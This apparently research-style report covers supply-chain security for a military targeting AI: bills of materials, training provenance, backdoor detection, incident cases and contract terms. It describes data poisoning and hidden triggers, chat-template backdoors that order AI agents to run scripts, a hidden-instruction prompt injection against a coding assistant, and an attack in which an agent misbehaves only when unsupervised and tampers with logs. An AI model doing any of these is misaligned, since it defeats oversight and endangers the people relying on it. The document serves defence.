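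A bill of materials is only a statement by its author. A signature shows who made the statement and that nobody altered it afterwards, but a contractor can sign a list that is false or mistaken. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says a bill of materials is not sufficient by itself and recommends connecting it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Those scanners look up known flaws, so they would not flag a backdoor that nobody had reported. Software can generate much of the bill of materials automatically, but most of the work is recovering information that nobody wrote down at the time.

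### A bill of materials for the Targeting AI

The table applies the G7 elements to the Targeting AI, on the assumption that the contractor hands over the training data, the settings it used and the weights at each stage.

| Entry | What the program office can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fielded model file | Its hash matches the file that passed the acceptance test | That the tested file was sound |
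| Base model | Its hash matches the developer's published file | How the developer trained it, and on what data |
| Military images and signals | They match the government's original recordings | That nobody tampered with the originals |
| Purchased satellite images | They agree with the government's own images of the same places | How the seller obtained and processed the rest |
| Labels | A sample agrees with the office's own labels | The remaining labels, and who applied them |
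| Fine-tuning | A repeat run gives the same or a similar model | Without a repeat run, that the contractor used only the listed data and settings |
| Software libraries | Their hashes match the publishers' releases | The publishers and their contributors |
| Quantisation and compilation | Repeating both steps gives the same file | The tools that perform them |
| Chips and firmware | Part numbers and firmware signatures are correct | The design and manufacture of the circuits |

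Even where the office can check an entry, a partial check may not reveal much. Suppose an attacker has mislabelled 250 of the 100,000 images in a training set. If the office relabels 1,000 images chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the attacker's images is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)^1,000, or about 92%. On average it would include two or three. But if honest labellers get 1% of images wrong, the sample would also include about ten ordinary mistakes, and the office would have little reason to treat the attacker's mislabelled images as sabotage.

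Records of origin are weakest for the base model. A developer that trained on web-scale data may list only "public web pages" and the dates it collected them. Millions of people wrote those pages, and some will have changed or disappeared since. A hash of the whole collection would identify the copy the developer used, but would not show who wrote each page or why. A bill of materials lists datasets rather than individual documents, so it would not identify a small set of poisoned documents, and 250 were enough to plant a crude backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

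The source named in an entry may also not be the real origin. Sherman gives the example of a university website that hosts datasets for testing image recognition. The university may have created them, or it may let anyone upload datasets. Many downloadable models are modified versions of earlier ones, so the entry for a base model may point to a predecessor with no documentation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes methods that would track every change to a dataset since its creation, but these are still in development.

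### How complete the records are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, measured how much of a bill of materials a program can fill in from public information. They found 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran OWASP's free generator on each one. The generator produces a record in CycloneDX format and scores its completeness out of 100.

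The average score was 54.3 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7. Even these scores make the records look more complete than they are, because 20 of the points are for basic fields, such as the record's format and serial number, that every record included. Only 39% of the records named a dataset, 25% gave training settings and 17% described technical limitations. Nearly every record had something in the description field, but only 211 of them, or 0.22%, had more than a placeholder there.

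Some fields, including those for training and intended use, were empty in all 97,940 records. Some developers had probably published this information and the generator failed to extract it, so the scores partly measure how well the generator works. The scores also count only whether a field has an entry, so a record with the wrong dataset scores as well as one with the right dataset. Documentation was better for models linked to a research paper. A dataset was named for 65% of them, compared with 35% of the others.

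A paid contractor can document its own work much more fully than a volunteer who uploads a model to a public site. But the contractor can't fill in the base model's history if the original developer never published it.

### Signed records of training

A bill of materials written after the work is finished depends on its author's memory and honesty. A signed build record comes from the build service that compiles the program. The service can record the hash of the source code, the commands it ran and the hash of the result, then sign the record with a key that the programmers cannot reach. The buyer still has to trust whoever runs the service, but not every programmer who uses it. SLSA, an industry framework, grades such records partly by how well the service resists tampering.

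Researchers have built similar systems for training models. Erfan and colleagues describe several, including AIBoMGen, which creates and signs a bill of materials during training, with hashes and details of the datasets and the computing environment. Atlas uses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can sign a statement about the program running inside them. It also keeps a transparency log, a list designed so that nobody can secretly change or remove old entries. Laminator and AICert also base their evidence on hardware. Hardware-based evidence makes it harder for a contractor's own administrators to fake a record, but the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

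A record of this kind could expose a contractor's engineer who edited the weights after training or delivered a model from a different run. It would not expose poisoned images that were in the dataset from the start, because it would correctly give the hash of the poisoned dataset. Most of the burden falls on the supplier, which has to run its training inside the recording system. Nobody can create such a record for a base model that has already been trained.

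Lugo and Davis found that US rules cover cybersecurity well but do not clearly require a record linking each release to its data versions, training settings, weights, software and configuration in the field. If the Targeting AI missed a vehicle, the program office might be unable to tell whether the cause was poisoned data, a tampered model or an exploited software flaw. It might also not know which earlier version was safe to restore. By contrast, they found that ordinary version control was generally sufficient for a conventional flight-planning program. Lugo and Davis based their ratings on one analyst's reading of the rules and did not examine how real programs keep records.

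### Rebuilding and retraining

In a reproducible build, the developer supplies the source code, the tools and exact instructions, and anyone who follows them should get an identical file. If the files' hashes match, the buyer doesn't have to trust the developer's build machine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends this approach for models as well as ordinary software. The buyer still has to trust the source code and the tools, because two people who use the same malicious compiler, like the one Ken Thompson described, will get matching files with the same backdoor.

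The program office would need fairly few resources to repeat the Targeting AI's quantisation and compilation if the contractor supplied the original weights and the exact versions of the tools. Comparing the result with the delivered file might reveal that someone had swapped the file after these steps, but a match would not rule out a backdoor. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, untampered compilers activated a backdoor already hidden in the weights, and repeating the compilation would activate it again.

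Training is much harder to repeat exactly. It usually starts from random numbers and shuffles the examples, and it combines results from many processors in an order that can vary, which changes the rounding. These small differences grow over thousands of steps, so two runs usually produce different weights, and therefore different hashes, even when nobody has tampered with either. Engineers can fix the random numbers and the order of the calculations on identical hardware, but this often slows training.

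The cost depends on how much of the training the office repeats. A common estimate for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Suppose the Targeting AI reads signals reports with a language model of 7 billion weights, which the contractor fine-tuned on 100 million tokens. Repeating the fine-tuning would take about 4 × 10^18 operations, or about three hours on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. If the base model's developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, repeating that would take 100,000 times as long, about 33 years on one such chip or 12 days on a thousand. A large armed force could afford this, but it would also need the developer's training data and code, which developers seldom release in full.

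An exact match between the repeat run and the delivered model would show that the declared data, code and settings produce that model. This would rule out secret edits to the weights and undeclared training data. But if the declared data was poisoned, the repeat run would reproduce the backdoor. It would also reproduce a backdoor planted through rigged random numbers, as in the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, unless the program office chose the numbers itself.

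An office that can repeat the fine-tuning can train its own copy on its own machines and field that, without having to match the contractor's file. Any edit to the contractor's weights then never reaches the unit. The office would still have to run the acceptance test on its copy, and it would still depend on the base model, the labels and the training code.

A partial audit takes less computing than repeating the whole training run. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training and logs the data used in each interval. An auditor then reruns some randomly chosen intervals and checks that each one produces the next saved weights, allowing for rounding. If the auditor reruns 50 of 1,000 intervals, the chance of catching a change confined to one interval is 5%. An attacker might also make many changes small enough to pass as rounding errors.

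### Code written by AI

Records of origin are also incomplete for the ordinary software around a model, much of which now comes from AI coding tools. Sandelin (2026) argues in *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?* that defence ministries cannot enforce a ban on such code. Sandelin works on AI for a NATO agency but published the essay in *War on the Rocks* as a personal view.

The argument rests on the fact that code has no watermark. If a person and an AI model write identical functions, no later inspection can show which of them wrote which. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI had written 20–30% of the code in some of the company's repositories, but outsiders have no reliable way to check the figure. AI-written code can reach a defence system through its operating system, drivers and open-source libraries, even if the contractor uses no AI to write its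 own code. Trent adds that coding assistants bring in code and dependencies that never appear in a traditional software bill of materials.

A ban could make matters worse. Sandelin expects that developers would keep using the tools to work faster but hide it, which would leave the ministry with no logs.

Sandelin is more worried about sabotage than about ordinary bugs. In one experiment the essay cites, researchers planted a backdoor in a code-writing model by poisoning 160 of its 80,000 training files, and standard detection tools missed the backdoor. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits put invisible instructions in a bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A coding assistant read the report, followed the instructions and installed a backdoor. An attacker could use the same trick to add a few lines to the program that prepares the Targeting AI's training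 images. The bill of materials would still list that program as the contractor's own work.

Sandelin's case against bans is strongest for shared software such as Linux, which has thousands of outside contributors. But a contractor that writes the Targeting AI's own code in a closed facility can control which tools its programmers use and log what those tools produce. The origin of code also matters less than the origin of weights, because a reviewer can read a suspicious function no matter who wrote it.

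Sandelin proposes record-keeping instead of a ban. Suppliers would provide records that the coding tools make as they generate code. If a coding model later turned out to be compromised, reviewers would know which code to check first. But Sandelin concedes that nobody in the supply chain keeps such records or has much incentive to start, and the records could not cover existing code.

Sandelin also recommends having a different AI model review the code, since a model is likely to miss its own systematic mistakes. But by Sandelin's account, nearly all coding tools run on three or four underlying models with overlapping training data, so a second model could easily miss the same mistakes.

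Human reviewers also miss many flaws. In a study that Sandelin cites, 30 professional developers looked for seven known flaws in a web application. They found 33% on average, and one in five found none. Sandelin reports that telling reviewers to concentrate on security makes them eight times better at detecting flaws, at no cost. That improvement cannot apply to the 33% average, because the result would exceed 100%, so it is unclear how much a program office would gain.

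The last proposal is to monitor how the code behaves in use. Monitoring doesn't depend on knowing who or what wrote the code, but malicious code that waits for a trigger may do nothing unusual until the attack begins.

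## How compromises come to light after delivery

A buyer that has accepted a tampered system may later discover the tampering from the system's behaviour or from someone who knows about it. The best-documented cases involve cipher machines and ordinary software, not AI models.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold machines that encrypted diplomatic and military messages. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with the American codebreaker William Friedman to sell his most advanced machines only to countries that the US government approved. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970. *Cryptography and the Global South* (Dover and Aldrich) counts more than 120 countries among its customers. The machines produced weaker ciphers than the buyers expected but did not reveal their keys. Encrypted messages therefore looked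 normal, but an agency with enough computing power could break them.

The BND withdrew from Crypto AG in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept it until February 2018, according to Coffee or Die's *Operation Rubicon*. By then, intelligence agencies had owned the company for nearly half a century.

Some customers had suspected the machines long before. Argentina repeatedly summoned Crypto AG's engineers over weak ciphers, but the BND and the American codebreaking agency, the NSA, approved the "fixes" that the engineers applied. When Syria complained in the 1970s, one engineer travelled to Damascus and actually repaired the weakness, and the company dismissed him in 1977.

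In the same year, a former head of research at Crypto AG told the Swiss federal police that the company belonged to German and American intelligence and weakened its exports on their orders. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of a Swiss parliamentary oversight body, describes the investigations that followed. The army's signals office did not obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country until 1982. A year later it reported that the circuits did not match the user documentation, but that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. The police investigated again in 1994, questioning Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two of them could describe alleged manipulation, and the police never established who owned the company.

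Swiss military intelligence had known about the weak ciphers since the autumn of 1993. It did not tell the police, and it set out to use the ciphers to read other countries' messages itself.

Public clues had little effect for years. The journalist James Bamford pointed to Crypto AG in a book in the early 1980s, and in 1986 President Reagan revealed that the United States had read Libyan messages. Iran arrested Bühler in 1992 and held him for nine months. He later publicly accused the company, and by 1996 countries including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia had cancelled or suspended contracts. The full story came out in 2020, after journalists obtained histories of the operation that CIA and BND veterans had written for their agencies.

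Dover and Aldrich suggest that many customers stayed because replacing the machines was expensive and the alternatives might have been no safer. Argentina may also have worried more about Chilean eavesdropping than American. The countries that had bought the machines said very little after the 2020 revelations. Swissinfo points out that any comment would have been an admission of negligence. An armed force that found a backdoor in its targeting system would have the same reason to keep quiet, and a military reason too.

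### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds sold network-management software to thousands of organisations, including US government departments. Attackers entered its systems in 2019 and added malicious code to the process that built its updates. Between March and June 2020, up to 18,000 customers installed an infected version. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, as Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* recounts.

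The updates carried valid signatures, and the malicious code waited for up to two weeks after installation before contacting the attackers, which helped it get past customers' tests. Government intrusion-detection systems missed it too. The security company FireEye found the code in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools, after an employee noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to a colleague's account.

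XZ Utils is a free data-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. One contributor did useful work on it for about three years, gained the right to publish new versions, and then released two with a backdoor in February and March 2024. Automated security tools did not detect the backdoor, and a bill of materials would not have helped, because the malicious code was part of a genuine component. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it about five weeks after the first release because remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time and taking half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached only a few versions of Linux, mostly test releases.

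A backdoor in a model's weights may leave no such clue. A typical image classifier performs the same calculations on every picture, so it takes no longer to give the attacker's answer than the right one. The backdoor can also work without any outside communication. If the Targeting AI fails to detect a truck with a painted roof, the only evidence may be the truck's absence from its output.

### Attacks on the AI supply chain

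Most known attacks on the AI supply chain have used ordinary malicious code. Some model files can run programs when a user loads them, and criminals have uploaded such files to sharing sites. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake language model that the security company JFrog found in November 2026. The model's settings file pointed to the attacker's code, which stole passwords and keys before the computer read any weights.

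Attackers have also targeted the software around models. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers used stolen login tokens to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to different companies' models. In July the security company ESET identified a large rise in malicious and suspicious tools for AI agents, according to *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026). *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a wider surge in attacks on open-source packages. A tampered package could give an attacker access to a contractor's training computers, and from there to the weights, but stolen passwords are valuable enough on their own to motivate such attacks.

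The best-known case of sabotage during training involved an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Reese and colleagues cite a Reuters report, based on Chinese media, that the intern allegedly altered code and made unauthorised changes to disrupt a model's training. ByteDance said in 2024 that it had dismissed the intern and that its commercial models were unaffected. The case shows how much access a junior insider can have, though the alleged aim was to disrupt the work rather than plant a hidden trigger.

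TrojAI's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and, as of January 2026, had found no coordinated backdoor attack on widely deployed AI systems. They said that nobody was then seeing hidden triggers in real-world use, but that this did not guarantee safety.

Düzgün has since found triggers in public models, although not in their weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. Five repositories contained malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times in total. The attackers had altered the chat template, a small program in the model file that adds text to each of the user's messages before the model reads it.

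According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the phrase "What is" made the template in three of the models insert a hidden order for any AI agent using the model to download and run a script. The other two files had a Windows program for controlling a victim's computer attached after the weights, in a part of the file that model-loading software does not read. After uploading these two files, the attacker changed their templates so that each answer began with a command for the user to run, which would unpack and start the hidden program. Anyone who had tested a copy downloaded before that change would have seen a model that behaved normally.

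KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that a copy of one file, with the same hash, was still available on another site, Ollama. Disabling a repository also does not remove copies that users have already downloaded.

### Are backdoor attacks rare or missed?

Backdoors in model weights are probably rare. Criminals can make money from stolen passwords straight away, whereas a backdoor takes effort to train and is useful only if a valuable target adopts the model. Researchers have also been looking for backdoors, and they would have a fair chance of noticing a crude one in a popular model.

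But the searches so far could have missed many compromised models. Suppose attackers had placed ten backdoored models among those that researchers scanned. A detector with a 90% chance of catching each one would almost certainly find at least one. If the chance were only 10%, the probability of finding none would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth for backdoors planted by real attackers. Düzgün's scan looked for altered templates and hidden programs and did not check the weights for backdoors.

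Even simple attacks can get past the checks on model-sharing sites. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, altered templates reduced the average accuracy of 18 models from 90% to 15% when a trigger was present and had no measurable effect otherwise. The altered templates passed every automated scan on the largest model-sharing site.

The attacks that come to light may also be the clumsier ones. An AI agent made the password-stealing fake model that JFrog found. The agent ran the malicious code on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it and published its own keys. Hugging Face gave no warning about a second fake model, which the same account uploaded five hours later, but removed it the same day.

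The evidence gives some support to the view that criminals seldom plant backdoors in the weights of popular public models, but it tells us almost nothing about a state that wants to sabotage one military system. Such a state could recruit an engineer at the fine-tuning contractor, and the finished model would never appear on a public site. If the state were saving the trigger for a war, there would be no victims yet to report the backdoor.

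### Logs and checks on unusual inputs

No test before delivery can rule out a backdoor, so Reese and colleagues recommend filtering a system's inputs during use and continuously monitoring it for unusual behaviour.

Monitoring depends on logs of each input and output, with the time, the sensor and the hash of the model. From the outputs alone, an investigator could see that the Targeting AI had called an object a fuel truck, but would need the image to see the pattern on its roof. Storing 5,000 image extracts a day, at two megabytes each, takes only ten gigabytes. But if the backdoor made the system overlook a vehicle completely, there would be no extract to store, and the evidence would be only in the full imagery, which takes far more space.

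A filter can also check each input before the model acts on it. The simplest kind flags inputs that differ greatly from the training data. It might catch a strange symbol on a roof, but it would also flag burning vehicles, new camouflage and anything else missing from peacetime training images. A trigger made from ordinary features, such as two common vehicles parked side by side, might not look unusual.

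Another kind of filter tests how much the output depends on small parts of the input. Reese and colleagues describe a defence for language models that hides random words and checks whether the answer changes sharply, since hiding part of a trigger may keep the backdoor from activating. A similar check for images could cover one part of the roof at a time. If covering one part changed the label from "fuel truck" to "missile launcher", an analyst should look at the picture. The system would have to process every image many times, which may be too slow for a small computer in the field.

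Operators need to record an agent's actions as well as its answers, and some backdoors may be able to exploit gaps in monitoring. In an attack called AdaptiveBackdoor, which Reese and colleagues summarise, the agent first judged whether a person was supervising it, for example by checking for a setting that let it act without the user's approval. It misbehaved only when supervision seemed absent, and its actions could include tampering with the logs. Operators should therefore keep the records on a separate computer that the agent cannot reach.

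### Comparing two models

A second model can help staff decide which outputs to check. Suppose the Targeting AI makes 5,000 identifications a day and another model labels the same objects. If they disagree on 2%, staff have 100 cases to review. At three minutes each, this takes five hours, compared with 250 hours to check everything.

Suppose an enemy paints a trigger on its missile launchers, which makes the Targeting AI label them as fuel trucks, and five of these launchers come into view each day. A sound second model would recognise most of them, so up to five of the 100 disagreements would involve painted launchers. One case might look like an ordinary mistake, but after a few days a reviewer could notice that the launchers all had the same pattern. This is less likely if staff review only some of the disagreements. If all five launchers are among the 100 and staff have time for only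 20, chosen at random, there is about a one-in-three chance that they see none of the launchers that day.

The check fails if both models derive from a base model that already contained the backdoor. Both then label the painted launchers as fuel trucks, and because they agree, none reaches a reviewer. The disagreement rate stays at about 2%, so the program office has no sign that anything is wrong.

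To find a shared backdoor, staff would have to review cases on which the models agree. If they checked 100 of the 4,900 agreed cases at random each day, they would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of the five launchers. Over a week, the chance would be about one in two, and a single mislabeled launcher might not make anyone suspicious.

Two models fine-tuned from the same base model are not independent, even if different contractors did the work, although fine-tuning might happen to weaken the backdoor in one of them. Two different base models can also share a backdoor if the contractors fine-tune them on the same poisoned images. A small model that the defence ministry trained from scratch on its own data would be a more independent check, but it would probably make more mistakes. If those mistakes raised disagreements to 10%, reviewers would have 500 cases a day, or 25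 hours of work.

The comparison should also include objects that only one model detects. Otherwise it would miss a vehicle that the Targeting AI had overlooked, even if the second model could detect it.

### Updates and informants

When the contractor delivers an update, the program office can run a fixed set of past inputs through the old and new versions and examine every case where the outputs differ. Engineers expect some differences after retraining, but a group of changes that the contractor's stated purpose does not explain is a sign of possible compromise. For example, an update meant to improve recognition in snow should not change how the system labels launchers in the desert. The comparison will reveal a new backdoor only if some of the stored inputs contain the trigger.

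The office should check the whole package, not just the weights, since an attacker can activate something planted earlier by changing a template. It should also keep copies of old versions. If researchers publish a better detector, or another user discovers a trigger, the office can test every version it has fielded.

A person with inside knowledge can reveal a compromise that monitoring may never find. In the Crypto AG case, a former head of research described the scheme to the police 43 years before journalists published the full story. Intelligence services might learn of a backdoor from a defector, an intercepted message or an enemy's documents. Even a vague tip is useful if it identifies a supplier for the program office to investigate, and it makes an alarm from a scan of that supplier's models more credible.

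But the tip has to reach someone who can act on it. Swiss police spent more than a year on an inquiry into Crypto AG while another part of the government already knew the answer. An intelligence service may withhold a warning to protect its source, or to exploit the same backdoor in systems that other countries use.

### Why wartime makes detection harder

An enemy has little reason to reveal a trigger in peacetime. The unit could use the Targeting AI in exercises for years, with good results and complete logs, before the first painted launcher appears. The early wrong answers would then come in wartime, when staff had the least time to study them.

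Misses caused by a compromise would also look like ordinary errors. If the system normally misses 10% of vehicles, it will miss about 20 out of 200 on a typical day, and chance alone will often change this number by about four. Five extra misses would bring the total to 25, which nobody would find unusual. In combat, staff may not know that the system has missed anything, because smoke and damage hide what was there and a missed vehicle may be gone by the time someone checks.

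Much of the evidence may never reach an analyst. A unit with a weak connection stores its logs locally, and it may overwrite them to save space or lose them with the vehicle that carries the computer. If ten isolated units each see one painted launcher, only someone with all ten records could notice the pattern. The program office could have units keep short records of each identification and small images of disputed cases, and send these first when they have a connection. The office would still have to collect any surviving full imagery later.

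Isolation makes it harder for an outsider to replace the model after delivery. It also limits the number of people who can install updates, so investigators have fewer suspects.

### Telling sabotage from drift or malfunction

Investigators should first copy the model, the surrounding software, the logs and the original sensor data, because engineers under pressure to get the system working may want to reinstall the software straight away, which could destroy the only copy of an altered file. Investigators should then compare the model's hash with the one recorded at the acceptance test. If the hashes differ, the file has changed since the test, through damage, an unrecorded update or deliberate replacement. A match rules out only changes made after the test.

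The next step is to rerun the recorded inputs, first with the same compiled model on the same type of hardware, since compilation can activate a backdoor. If the error does not recur, a faulty sensor, an overheating computer or another temporary condition may have caused it. If it does recur, investigators can try the inputs on earlier versions, on the base model if it can perform the task, and on an independent model.

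| Possible cause | Typical pattern of errors | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Errors increase across many vehicles as the season, terrain or equipment changes | Compare accuracy on old and recent images with reliable labels |
| Malfunction | Errors follow one sensor, computer or damaged file | Run the same inputs on another machine with a verified copy |
| Backdoor | Errors are rare overall but very likely when one feature is present | Add the feature to other images and remove it from the originals |

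An analyst could edit the pattern painted on the launchers onto 200 pictures of launchers that the system had identified correctly. If the system then mislabeled 180 of them, but only 20 when the analyst added a different pattern of the same size instead, this would be strong evidence that the first pattern causes the error. Removing the pattern from the pictures of the painted launchers should also restore the correct label.

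The experiment would still not prove sabotage, because a natural trojan can produce the same result. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also warns that harmless failures in developing a model can produce behaviour resembling a backdoor. To show intent, investigators would have to find out how the model learned the error. They might find 300 training images in which someone had added the pattern and changed the label, and then use the contractor's access records to identify the account responsible. The account's owner might be guilty, or an outsider might have stolen the password.

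The enemy's behaviour is weaker evidence. If its launchers carried the pattern from the first day of the war, the enemy probably already knew the pattern's effect, but it could have found a natural weakness by testing a similar model. Investigators may be left, as the Swiss signals office was in 1983, with a suspicious discrepancy and no proof. The program office can still withdraw the model to protect the unit, because that decision requires less certainty than convicting an engineer.

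### Fallback procedures

The unit has to decide what to do with the system before the investigation is finished. Going back to the previous version is quick and will remove a backdoor that arrived with the latest update. It will not help if the backdoor came from the base model, since earlier versions probably contain it too. A replacement built on a different base model and trained on separately checked data is safer, but the program office would need to have it ready before the emergency, test it on the unit's hardware, and keep it up to date.

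Analysts can also take over some of the system's work. Checking all 5,000 identifications would take about 31 analysts working eight-hour shifts, so most units could check only some of them. They could start with any identification that might lead to an attack, and require a second source, such as radar or intercepted signals, that does not pass through the suspect model. To find vehicles the system missed, analysts would also have to search some of the imagery without looking at the system's list first. With these checks, the unit would process less information and might miss fleeting targets.

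The program office can limit the disruption if it knows which functions depend on the suspect part. For example, a fault in the image model may leave the signals reports usable. With good bills of materials, the office can also warn other programs that use the same base model or training data, even if the contract does not require the supplier to report the problem.

An enemy could also exploit a unit that falls back too readily, by painting meaningless symbols on its vehicles or spreading a rumour of a backdoor in the hope that commanders will switch off a sound system. The program office therefore needs to decide beforehand how much evidence justifies each step. One unexplained miss might lead to extra checks, while a pattern that reliably changes the output in a replay test would justify suspending the affected function. The unit should practise working without the system in peacetime,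 or its analysts may no longer have the skills to do so when they need them.

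## Security requirements a military buyer can put in a contract

A unit that suspects a backdoor needs logs, old versions of the model and a replacement model, and it will usually have them only if the program office required them in the contract. The office has the most bargaining power before it chooses a supplier. Once units depend on the system, the supplier can charge more for access to the weights or refuse it.

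### Ranking the use by possible harm

The program office can start by assessing what would happen if the system failed at the worst possible moment and nobody noticed. An ordinary risk assessment multiplies the harm from a failure by its probability, which might come from the error rate in tests. This understates the danger of a backdoor, because the enemy decides when to trigger it. A targeting AI that misses 10% of vehicles on average might miss every vehicle in one armoured column.

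The ranking also depends on whether a person could catch the mistake. If an office assistant misquotes a regulation, its user can look the regulation up, but the Targeting AI's operator cannot check a vehicle that never appears on the list. A model that many systems share should rank higher than its individual uses suggest, because one trigger could make all those systems fail together.

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill introduced in June 2026, would put the Targeting AI in its top category, "high-consequence", which includes AI that supports lethal targeting even if it only recommends targets. An official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve such a system in writing before units used it in operations.

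Without a ranking, a ministry may spread its few specialists evenly over hundreds of tools. Ranking costs little money, but a manager in a hurry has an incentive to choose a low rank. Uses also change after purchase. For example, a tool bought to sort images for analysts may later supply target lists. The contract should therefore require a new ranking, and any extra checks that follow from it, before the ministry uses a tool for a new purpose.

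### Setting the evidence required

When it invites bids, the office should list the evidence it wants, so that suppliers can include the cost in their prices and keep records from the first day. A contractor that doesn't keep a training log can't recreate it later. For the Targeting AI, the office would want an AI bill of materials, a hash of the model at each stage, the exact training data and settings, and test results from the hardware that units will use. It should also ask who labelled the images and which employees could change the labels.

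US buying rules leave much of the choice of security requirements to the buying office. Lugo and Davis, writing about models whose performance drifts, point out that the government has to know which controls to ask for, or it is more likely to depend on whatever approach the contractor chooses.

Storing the evidence is fairly cheap. If the Targeting AI includes a language model with 7 billion weights, one copy takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A thousand copies saved during fine-tuning would take 14 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. An auditor who wanted to rerun parts of the training would also need the temporary values that the training program keeps for each weight, which could bring the total to about 100 terabytes. The larger expense is paying engineers to document their work and specialists to read it.

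The base model's developer may have incomplete records or refuse to share them. A signed statement that the developer knows of no tampering would give the buyer a legal claim if the developer lied, but it would not rule out tampering the developer had missed. The buyer can record what is missing and compensate by scanning the model more, adding a second model of different origin, or narrowing the model's use.

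### Securing access to the model and its records

The contract must also specify how much of the system the buyer can examine. Each access level in the table includes those above it. Access to the weights includes the model's architecture and the code needed to run it.

| Level of access | Checks it allows | What it leaves hidden | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Acceptance tests, comparison with a second model, and a few scans if the supplier reveals word probabilities | Whether the model now running is the one that passed the test, and what a rare trigger would do | The buyer depends on the supplier and host for most of its assurance |
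| Weights | Hash checks, weight analysis, trigger inversion, probes, and tests of the compiled model on field hardware | Poisoned examples, false labels and undeclared training steps | The supplier risks theft of a valuable asset, and the buyer needs specialists and secure storage |
| Full training records | Searches of the data, relabelling of samples, repeat training, and tracing an error to its source | Poison that looks like ordinary data, and work by earlier developers who kept no records | The supplier reveals trade secrets, and both sides need more staff time |

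Access can differ by component. The Targeting AI has to run without a connection, so the office needs the weights of every model in it. The office can reasonably demand full training records from the fine-tuning contractor, because that work uses government data and money. For the base model, it may have to settle for the weights and whatever history the developer has published.

A right to inspect the main contractor's work is less useful if a data-labelling firm two levels down the supply chain can refuse inspection. The contractor therefore has to put the same terms in its own subcontracts. If a supplier will not hand over its records in advance, it could deposit them with a trusted third party, which would release them after an agreed event such as a suspected compromise or the supplier's bankruptcy. The buyer would have to check from time to time that the deposited records are complete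 and up to date.

According to Lugo and Davis, US policy already directs programs to plan early for the intellectual property and data rights they will need. For AI, those rights should cover retraining by another company as well as inspection. Otherwise a program might find poisoned images in the training data but have no right to train a clean replacement.

Each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft, and an enemy with the weights can search for natural weaknesses without touching the supply chain. The office should ask only for access that it has the staff to use and the means to protect.

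### Testing independently

The company that built a system should not be the only one to test it. An insider who knows the test images can choose a trigger that does not appear in them, so the buyer should keep its own test set secret and change part of it for each release. Independent testers can also notice mistakes that the builders have stopped seeing. Hiring them adds expense and delay, and for secret programs they need security clearances, which few AI specialists have.

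TrojAI's final report recommends red teams, certification and layered defences. A red team, which plays the attacker, could plant known backdoors in 20 copies of the Targeting AI's model and mix them with clean copies to see how many the office's scanner finds. The office would then have a detection rate measured on the system itself instead of one measured on someone else's models. If each copy needed about three hours of fine-tuning on one fast chip, all 20 would take about 60 hours of computing, though designing the attacks would take experts much longer.

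If the scanner found 18 of the 20, the office could be 95% confident that it catches at least 72% of such backdoors. The result would not cover kinds of backdoor the red team had not thought of. Red-team members should come from outside the contractor. The office must destroy the sabotaged copies or mark them clearly, so that nobody fields one by mistake.

In certification, an approved body examines a model or its supplier and issues a certificate. Ten programs that use the same base model could share the cost of one examination, but if the examiner misses a backdoor, staff on all ten may check the model less carefully. No examiner can currently certify that a large model is free of backdoors, so a useful certificate would list the model file's hash, the checks it passed and the kinds of attack those checks cover. It should lapse when the weights change.

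Layered defence combines checks that work in different ways, such as records of origin, scans, input filters and monitoring. If three checks each missed 30% of attacks independently, only 2.7% would get past all three. If they tended to miss the same attacks, up to 30% would. The office gets more protection from adding a different kind of check than from buying a third scanner that looks for the same small patches.

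### Controlling updates

The contract should prohibit changes to the fielded system without the office's approval. One way to enforce this is to make the unit's computer accept only updates that both the contractor and the office have signed. Someone who stole the contractor's key then couldn't install a malicious update with that key alone. The rule should cover the weights, templates, settings, libraries and compiler, because a change to any of them can introduce or activate a backdoor.

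Lugo and Davis describe an April 2025 White House memorandum on buying AI that gives agencies useful contract terms. These provide for continued testing after purchase, test data that the agency controls, a way to return to an earlier version, and performance standards that each new version must meet. But Lugo and Davis warn that an office may treat a major model change as an ordinary software update and skip the more demanding checks that AI needs.

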